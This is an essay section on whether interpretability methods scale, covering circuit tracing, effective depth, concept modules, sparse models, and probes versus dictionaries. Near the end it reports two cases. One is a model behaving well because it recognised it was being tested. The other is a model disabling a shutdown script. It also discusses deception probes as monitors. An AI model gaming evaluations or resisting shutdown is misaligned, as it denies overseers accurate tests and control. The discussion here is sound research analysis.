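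Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by replacing a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.

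For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the output matches the original model's exactly. The effect of one feature s on a later feature t is then simply

effect = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them. The effects of everything that feeds into t add up to its input. One prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", leads the model to complete the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

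Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. Haiku's had 30 million features, 235 of them active, and an error of 21.7 percent. At those rates, a 20-token prompt would activate about 1,800 features in the small model and 4,700 in Haiku, or roughly 1.5 million and 11 million pairs. Haiku therefore had more active features to trace and a larger reconstruction error, even though its transcoder was three times the size. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for sparse autoencoders.

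Nobody can read a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the features that most affect the output. This cuts the number of features about tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent. The remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then have to work out what the features represent, group similar ones by hand, and test their explanation by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues write that understanding a graph takes considerable time and effort. Even then, the team that studied Haiku got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts.

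Some failures come from holding attention fixed. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of World War II, the graph traced its answer of "B" to features active just after the letter B, but it didn't show how the model had picked the right option. Patching had at least located the heads that do this in Chinchilla. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a different method that identifies the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. It needs only one run of the model and no transcoder.

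Reconstruction error can also hide the important part of a graph. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the scrambled words because almost everything in the graph for those words was reconstruction error. The graphs also become less reliable over many layers. When the researchers changed a feature, the graph's predictions were reasonably accurate one layer later, but discrepancies built up in the layers after that. This could be a bigger problem in deeper models.

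Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings on small open models. In a joint review by Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They call extending the graphs to larger models "ongoing work" and note that small models' behaviors are often less interesting than Haiku's.

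### Whether extra layers add steps

A deeper model could use its extra layers for additional steps of reasoning, which would make its circuits longer, or it could spread the same steps over more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found more support for the second possibility.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' contributions much more than skipping one in the second half. Except for a few near the end, layers in the second half also had very little effect on how the model processed later tokens, though they still mattered for predicting the next token. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the model's prediction and doesn't compute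 new intermediate results. The model also didn't rely more on later layers for questions that needed more steps.

One study fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of the 28-layer model corresponded to the middle of the 48-layer one. This suggests that the larger model mostly spreads the same computations over more layers. But a linear map can predict most of an activation and still miss a new computation that is rare or accounts for only a small part of the activation, so the result doesn't rule out such computations in the larger model.

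Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where each Qwen2.5 model switches from building up features to refining them. One of their measures finds where layers stop mostly erasing what is in the residual stream and start strengthening it. Another decodes a prediction from each layer and finds where its distance from the final prediction drops below half the maximum. For the instruction-tuned models on a test of everyday language understanding, they found:

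| Model | Total layers | Layers before switch, first measure | Layers before switch, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 17 (61%) | 22 (79%) |
| 7B | 28 | 18 (64%) | 26 (93%) |
| 14B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 41 (85%) |
| 32B | 64 | 44 (69%) | 61 (95%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays roughly constant, which fits the first measure better than the second. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on school mathematics, the switch came after only two layers by the second measure. The two measures also give different estimates of how much of each model is refinement.

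Even if the share is constant, the number of layers before the switch rises from 17 to 44 on the first measure. A researcher tracing a circuit would have more layers to follow, though the extra ones may repeat similar steps. Cross-layer transcoders can shorten these repeated chains. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but no longer shows how the layers reinforce one another.

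Models can still combine steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and found that features for Texas led to features for saying "Austin", alongside a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". Such a sequence could fit within the first half of a model's layers. Csordás and colleagues found evidence that harder questions don't extend it into later layers, but they tested only 20 questions at each level of difficulty.

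### Expert layers

Mixture-of-experts models also complicate circuits. In each expert layer, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. A layer that uses 8 of 128 experts per token has about 1.4 trillion possible selections. Two prompts that call for the same behavior may use different experts, so a circuit found on one prompt may not cover the other. Researchers can ignore the experts a prompt doesn't use, but they also have to explain why the router selected the others.

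Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, a 244-million-parameter model that combines experts with layers that share weights. They trained both on mathematics problems, then erased the information at each token and layer to see how long each model kept using it. MoEUT used more of its depth, and how much it used seemed to depend more on the problem. The comparison covers only four examples, and shared weights may explain the result better than experts do, because they make a step learned for one layer available in the others.

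## Models trained to be interpretable at larger sizes

Most of the models discussed so far were trained only to predict text or behave as assistants, with no reward for being easy to interpret. If different training made models easier to interpret as they grew, the difficulty of large models would come from the usual training rather than their size. Two projects test this at several model sizes. The company Guide Labs trains models to express their predictions in terms of named concepts, while OpenAI trains models with so few connections that people can read their circuits.

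### A layer of concepts before the output

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the Guide Labs method. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labeled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

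During training, a concept module sits between the last layer and the output. It splits the final activation h into three vectors:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for the known concepts on the list. The vector û is a similar sum for about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model forms for itself during training. The residual, ε, is whatever the other two leave out. The model scores each possible token y by multiplying h by a vector W_y, so the score splits the same way:

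score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the token "Canberra" has a score of 8. Known concepts such as Australian cities might contribute 4, discovered concepts 3 and the residual 1. These contributions add up exactly to the score only because ε is defined as h minus the other two vectors. Anyone could split an ordinary model's final activation this way, using any directions. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the directions match their names, so training adds three penalties that push the module to detect the labeled concepts, use discovered concepts to capture what the labeled ones miss, and keep the two groups from overlapping.

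The module explains only the last step of the computation. An ordinary stack of layers still produces h, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The module can show that Australian cities raised the score for "Canberra", but not how the earlier layers recognized that the passage was about Australia.

### Four metrics

Concept loss measures how well the module detects labeled concepts in new text. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module combines a concept's strengths k₁ to k_T at the passage's T tokens into one probability:

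P(concept appears) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_T)

The loss compares this probability with the label and averages over all the concepts. Lower is better.

Concept independence loss measures how much k̂ and û vary together. It should also be low, because if they overlap, the same information could count as either known or discovered.

Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

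contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For "Canberra", this is 7/8, or 0.875.

To measure known concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens that its direction promotes most. "ISBN" and "paperback" would match the publishing concept. Training doesn't directly reward this alignment, so the test is more independent than the other three.

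### Laws for compute, size and data

Madsen and colleagues trained models from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. Some predict the next token, while others are diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. The researchers fitted two laws to each metric m:

m(C) = e ± A C^(−β)

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^(−α) + A_D D^(−β))

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value the metric approaches as scale grows without limit. The other letters are fitted constants, and the sign depends on whether the metric should fall or rise. The joint law can give different predictions for a large model trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot, even if both used the same compute.

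All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. The compute law explained 49 to 75 percent of the variation between saved models (R²), and the joint law explained 62 to 94 percent. Concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, alignment mainly on the amount of data, and contribution on both. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post about the same research, suggests that a larger model has more room for concepts and that more data clarifies what each one means.

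The researchers then used the laws to predict the metrics for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens:

| Metric | Better when | Compute law | Joint law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

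Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted, but it was better only than the compute law predicted. The loss was two and a half times what the joint law predicted, even though the joint law fitted the smaller models better.

The other predictions were close, which is impressive because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the fits. But some of these metrics have little room to change. In a side experiment, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had already reached an alignment of about 3.7. The fits cover only a 31-fold range of compute, so they provide little evidence of where each metric levels off.

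### What the improvement means

We should expect larger models to do better on three of the four properties, because training directly rewards those three. Guide Labs acknowledges that the metrics test the interface the model was trained to provide.

Concept loss is similar to probe error, because the known part of the module is in effect a set of 33,732 probes trained along with the model. Wu and Wei found that probe error also falls with size in ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues trained matching models without the module, and fitting the same probes to those models would show how much of the improvement comes from the new training.

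The concept loss values are hard to interpret on their own, because a loss near zero doesn't mean near-perfect detection. If ten concepts applied to each passage, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would have a concept loss of about 0.0027, not much worse than Steerling-8B's 0.002. The real baseline depends on how many labels each passage has.

Independence loss depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as on how closely they are related. Halving the lengths of both k̂ and û would cut the loss to one-sixteenth without making them any less related. Some of the fall in loss in larger models could therefore come from shorter vectors.

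A more basic limitation is that the list of concepts stays the same while the models grow. The smallest model has 320 dimensions for 33,732 known concepts, or about 105 concepts per dimension. Steerling-8B has 4,096 dimensions, or about 8 concepts per dimension. The module also makes up about 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B's, so it isn't surprising that larger models accommodate a fixed list more easily. But larger models probably represent more features, and any that aren't on the list have to go into the discovered concepts, whose number is also fixed, or into the residual.

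The contribution metric doesn't measure how much of the score comes from discovered concepts alone. If known concepts contributed 1 to the score for "Canberra" and discovered ones contributed 6, the result would still be 0.875. The discovered concepts have no names after training, so somebody has to work out what they mean, as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

Even some of the known concepts are vague. People saw lists of words characteristic of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names, and in 55 percent of responses they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept. The naming seems sound, because when people later compared possible names for some of these lists, they rated the automatically generated names slightly above names written by other people. The model that rates alignment also wrote the original tags, so it may favor its own way of dividing up subjects.

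The residual accounts for about 12 percent of Steerling-8B's token scores by the contribution measure, but that percentage understates its importance. In a side experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a residual scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where guessing would score 0.25, while one trained with a residual scored 0.36. A small residual can also determine which of two tokens scores higher when their scores are otherwise close.

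### When more training made the metrics worse

The metrics didn't improve steadily during Steerling-8B's training. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then slipped. Independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the training schedule, which by then masked most of the text and relied less on the correct concept labels. Further training with a different schedule lowered the loss to 1.55. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86, but slightly improved contribution and alignment. Training details can evidently outweigh the effect of scale, at least for independence.

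Reasonable scores on the four metrics don't guarantee that a concept module gives good control over the model through steering. Steering adds more of a concept's direction, which should make the model write about that concept because it uses the direction to make predictions. Late in pretraining, steered text expressed the concept more strongly than prompted text, but the writing was much worse. On a combined score out of 2, steering reached 1.02 and prompting 1.16. Some of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. After the researchers trained the model specifically to respond to steering, the steering score rose to 1.15.

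The evidence supports the claim that training can keep a fixed list of concepts readable, and make it somewhat more readable, as models grow. It doesn't establish that large models become easier to understand overall. Guide Labs made all these measurements itself and has a commercial interest in the result, since it built a product around Steerling-8B. The company released the model, so others can check the model's scores, but checking the scaling laws would take much more work because it requires training a new series of models.

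### The cost in capability

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8 percent, ranging from 48.2 for Llama 2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a partly different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 percent for five other instruction-tuned models.

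The models in these comparisons also differ in data, compute and design, so the comparisons don't show how much the concept module itself reduces performance. Measuring this would require an 8-billion-parameter model with the same training but no module. Madsen and colleagues made this comparison at smaller sizes, and they conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. Prediction loss even fell slightly faster with the module as compute increased. They attribute this to the smallest models, which the oversized module holds back most, so the result doesn't suggest that the module would help a large model.

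### Models with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, try to simplify the computation inside the layers, which the concept module does not change. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

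The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. A circuit's size was the number of nonzero weights connecting its components. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

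The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

Another circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is better evidence that they understood the circuit than reproducing its behavior on the original task.

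Gao and colleagues found that making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed produced smaller circuits and better predictions. By contrast, setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. The wider model has more neurons but no more connections to explain, so each neuron has fewer connections on average. For example, spreading 10 million connections over a million neurons instead of 100,000 would leave each neuron with a tenth as many.

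A much more capable model would probably also need more connections. Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. They also describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. Training still computes an update for every weight, including those that return to zero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights to update.

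Interpreting the circuits also takes human effort. The researchers worked through circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The trend with size comes from the same 20 tasks at every size, so it doesn't show how many circuits a larger model would need for everything else it can do.

Sparse models might still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP step. The sparse model would then serve as an interpretable stand-in and would not need to be deployed. They describe these results as preliminary. A stand-in for a large model would also need enough connections to reproduce what that model does, so size would still be a problem.

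A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. In an ordinary model, one weight can do different things in many different circuits. The study reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which wasn't true of an ordinary Pythia model with 70 million parameters. It used OpenAI's existing sparse model and a small one trained on simple stories, so it extends the result to individual weights but not to larger models.

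## Which approach scale favors

Neither Guide Labs nor OpenAI has produced a readable model that matches the most capable ordinary ones, so researchers still have to decide how to study models that nobody trained to be interpretable. According to one argument, model size should settle the choice between top-down and bottom-up work:

1. Named concepts become easier to read as models grow.
2. The cost of a full account of a model's features and circuits grows faster than the tools improve.
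3. People can name the questions that matter in advance.
4. Researchers should therefore shift effort toward named concepts.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should start from patterns across many neurons, as in representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. They compare language models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't ask everyone to abandon bottom-up work, but they think the field should spend less on it and plan as though it will fail.

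Much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case rests on interpretability's poor track record, most of which has little to do with model size. For example, saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that drove a model's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Saliency maps can have this flaw whatever the model's size. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Potts (2025) disputes this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, citing, among other examples, the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. The argument from scale rests on separate premises, whatever the track record so far.

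### Easier to read, given good labels

The claim that named concepts become easier to read as models grow has the best evidence. Probe error fell with size in every combination of task and model family that Wu and Wei tested. Some of that improvement may come from larger models storing more facts, but this hardly weakens the argument, because people can use a monitor without knowing why it works.

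The exceptions matter more because they include deception, the concept that safety researchers most want to detect. Probes for problem difficulty improved only slightly with size, and deception probes often failed on lies unlike the ones in their training data. Scale doesn't make examples of deception easier to label, and it may make them harder to collect if larger models are better at recognizing tests. So scale helps most with concepts that people can already label reliably, and deception isn't clearly one of them.

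Top-down work includes steering models as well as reading concepts from them. Steering didn't improve steadily with size, so the premise supports using probes to monitor a model more than using directions to control it.

### How much a full account would take

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation of an advanced model could be both complete and short enough to use. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. A short summary would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

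A paragraph probably can't stand in for the model, but an explanation of the model doesn't have to fit in one person's head. Olah compares a translated network to the Linux kernel, which programmers maintain without anyone memorizing it.

A reply under Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) already contains an objection to this answer. Even if a researcher only has to answer one question at a time and can take as long as she likes to look things up, she can't be certain of her answer until she shows that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. For that, she needs an account of the rest of the model. She could settle for a good argument instead of certainty, but self-repair makes even that difficult in practice. This objection is stronger than the one about kilobytes, and it applies with more force to larger models because they have more parts that could overturn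 the answer.

Gao is the first author of both the GPT-4 dictionary study and the work on models with few connections. He wrote the post to defend full understanding as a goal, and in it he points out how much simpler circuits have become. The 2022 circuit for naming the indirect object has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it doesn't cover the MLPs. In the newer models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward, because his team trained new models to be interpretable rather than explaining an existing one. He also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. Bottom-up tools have therefore improved a lot on small models, but they don't meet the standard for a full explanation of a model of any size.

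Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team explains why it stopped. Larger dictionaries keep revealing concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. Models now also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single behavior can extend over thousands of tokens. The team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behavior, plus a long tail of messier rules that also help performance. It attributes interpretability's successes to the clear structure and sees little progress on the rest.

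There is good evidence that fully explaining a larger model takes more resources. The compute needed to train GPT-4's dictionaries grows faster than the number of latents, but the price of describing each latent has fallen, and better methods could also reduce the compute needed for training. Researchers have measured how some of these requirements grow, but not how quickly new methods offset them, so any claim about whether the requirements will grow faster than the tools improve is a forecast.

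### One question against a whole dictionary

Even if a full account of a model takes a lot of work, it could be worthwhile for someone with enough questions. We can roughly estimate how many questions that would take, using prompt injection as the example question and the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Wu and Wei needed 8,200 labels on the smaller model and 1,300 on the larger one to reduce probe error to 0.10.

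The calculation measures compute as parameters times tokens and assumes that each labeled example is 100 tokens long:

probe cost = model parameters × labels × 100

It ignores the fitting of the probe, which takes very little compute. The dictionary covers one layer. Its encoder and decoder each have one parameter for every pair of latent and dimension, and training takes about three times as much compute per parameter as simply running a model:

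dictionary cost = tokens × (model parameters + 3 × 2 × width × latents)

The calculation assumes a million latents and a billion training tokens for the smaller model. For the larger one, it assumes ten times as many latents and 4.5 times as many tokens, based on the GPT-4 result for how training text grows with dictionary size. The tenfold increase is invented, because Gao and colleagues' comparison shows that larger models need more latents but gives no ratio for these two.

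| Model | Probe for one question | Dictionary for one layer | Questions at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | about 5,000 |
| 72B | 9.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | about 270,000 |

The larger model has ten times the parameters but needs only about a sixth of the labels, so its probe takes 1.6 times as much compute, while its dictionary takes almost 90 times as much. For 10,000 questions, training a dictionary takes less compute than training separate probes on the small model, but more on the large one. The same is true for a list as long as Guide Labs' 33,732 concepts.

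The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions, but whether it rises with model size depends on them less. Even if the larger model needed no more latents or training text than the smaller one, the break-even point would rise from about 5,000 questions to about 13,000.

Labels usually cost more than compute. At ten cents per human-written label, a question costs $820 on the smaller model and $130 on the larger one. At EleutherAI's estimated prices, describing and checking the latents would cost about $6,100 for the smaller dictionary and $61,000 for the larger. Leaving compute aside, the dictionary becomes cheaper at the eighth question on the small model and at about the 470th on the large one. These break-even points are far lower than the ones based on compute, but they also rise with model size.

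Both versions assume, in the dictionary's favor, that it contains a latent for every question and that the latent works as well as a probe. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that when DeepMind used dictionaries to detect harmful intent in users' messages, a simple baseline did better.

On these assumptions, scale favors probes for anyone with a list of questions. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model contains anything dangerous has no complete list, so they can't compare their number of questions with the break-even point.

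### Questions nobody has asked

Researchers sometimes know in advance which important questions to ask. For years they had worried that models might behave differently when tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. According to Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The direction might also have contained something related to misalignment and so caused some of the bad behavior itself, though Nanda's team doubts that it did.

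Other discoveries began without a named concept. Two researchers working with Nanda's team used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. They came across latents that seemed to be active on the name of a person or thing only if the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to be active only if it didn't. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Anyone could have trained a probe for "the model recognizes this name", but the researchers hadn't set out to look for it. Once somebody has found a concept, it seems easy to have named beforehand, which makes the premise look stronger than it is.

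In science, the main reason to look inside a model may be to find concepts that people have no names for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI systems predict protein and DNA sequences using patterns that people often struggle to understand, and that interpretability research has begun to help. Chess grandmasters similarly learned unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero.

Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of debugging software. A programmer can add a line that prints one value, run the program, and repeat until the fault is clear. She learns one thing from each run, and it can mislead her. With a debugger, she can see the program's whole state at once and often notices that she had assumed something false. Gao is right about what probes miss, but no current bottom-up tool shows a large model's whole state.

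Researchers can also find unexpected problems without bottom-up work. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model always complied, and they never had to look at its activations. This method fails if the written reasoning leaves out the cause, but it is an easy first step with a model of any size.

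The premise therefore holds for monitoring known dangers but not for open-ended audits. Scale probably makes this problem more serious, because the more a model can do, the more people can overlook when they write their list.

### Learning from small models

Bottom-up researchers may not need to start with the largest models. Gao accepts that his sparse training method can't scale to frontier models. He hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, the smallest and oldest model in OpenAI's GPT series, and use what he learns to build an interpretable GPT-2. Patterns that recur in small models could also make later methods more efficient.

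Some earlier results support this. Pythia models of different sizes name the indirect object in largely the same way, and starting from a small model's dictionary can save up to half the compute of training one for a larger model. But a large model takes more work to explain partly because it has many features that the small model lacks. Nanda's team is similarly wary of toy models and GPT-2 small because those models' quirks may not carry over to the models people use.

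In an online discussion, one researcher reported hearing that more techniques work on larger language models and that they give clearer signals. Another doubted this and would "weakly bet" that larger models are harder to interpret, even apart from having more abilities to study. A third suggested that both could be right, because techniques might work better on larger models while smaller models are still easier to interpret. In that case, people who develop techniques for large models should test them on large models, even if nobody can fully interpret one.

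The comparison fits the measurements fairly well, since probes work better on larger models while dictionaries leave more of them unexplained. The bet is harder to judge because it concerns the same behavior in models of different sizes. One method found that circuits for simple tasks had more components in larger Pythia models, but another found no steady increase with size in Pythia or Qwen2.5.

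Stronger models could also do much of the work, as a commenter who agreed with Gao suggested, and Nanda's team already has AI agents carry out some of its investigations. But these models can also write and label training examples for probes, so automation saves labor in both approaches. In bottom-up work, it helps most with tasks that now take people's time, such as grouping the features in an attribution graph. It does less to reduce the compute that dictionaries need or the error they leave behind.

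### Combining the two

Nanda's current position lies between the two sides. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he still recommends sparse autoencoders to researchers who don't know what is happening in a model and need hypotheses, but says that probes and steering vectors work better for researchers who already know which concept they want to detect or change. His team had expected detectors made from autoencoder latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Google nevertheless released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries three weeks after the team announced its pivot.

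In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger, who develops methods for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm, argues that anyone who has the data to say what a feature should do can use it to train a better detector than the dictionary provides. If so, a dictionary is most useful before researchers know what to look for. They could use it to find a candidate concept, collect examples of that concept, train a probe on them, and test by steering whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

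On a larger model, the probe usually needs fewer labels, but the dictionary takes more compute. The dictionary doesn't have to be complete, since one that covers even a small fraction of the features may reveal something unexpected. This plan's weakness is that dictionaries find common concepts first, so an incomplete one is most likely to miss rarely active features, including dangerous ones.

This combination supports a smaller shift of effort than Hendrycks and Hiscott propose. Scale is a reason to start with a probe when researchers already have a question and can get good labels, but it doesn't show that bottom-up work will fail, and that work also provides new questions. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and directs its advice to the next researcher deciding what to work on, not to the whole field. Someone replying to Gao from the pragmatic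 side thought the two camps might largely agree on what to do, and objected mainly to promoting a goal they considered probably impossible.

Anthropic is the company most closely associated with the bottom-up approach. Its *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an essay on the long-term hopes behind the research, put superposition first and treated scalability as a later challenge. Amodei has since said he hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison favors their side, because an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

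Anthropic uses both approaches. It started from a named concept when steering Sonnet 4.5, but two of its tools from 2026, the Jacobian lens and natural-language autoencoders, don't fit neatly into either category. Researchers can use either tool to find new questions without a dictionary, so the table's figures for dictionaries may overstate the resources needed for discovery in a large model.

However, the explanations that natural-language autoencoders write often contain false claims. The blogger yogesh warns in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the model writing them can invent the thinking that researchers want to monitor. Researchers therefore have to test each claim, and if it names a concept, they can test it with a probe and steering.
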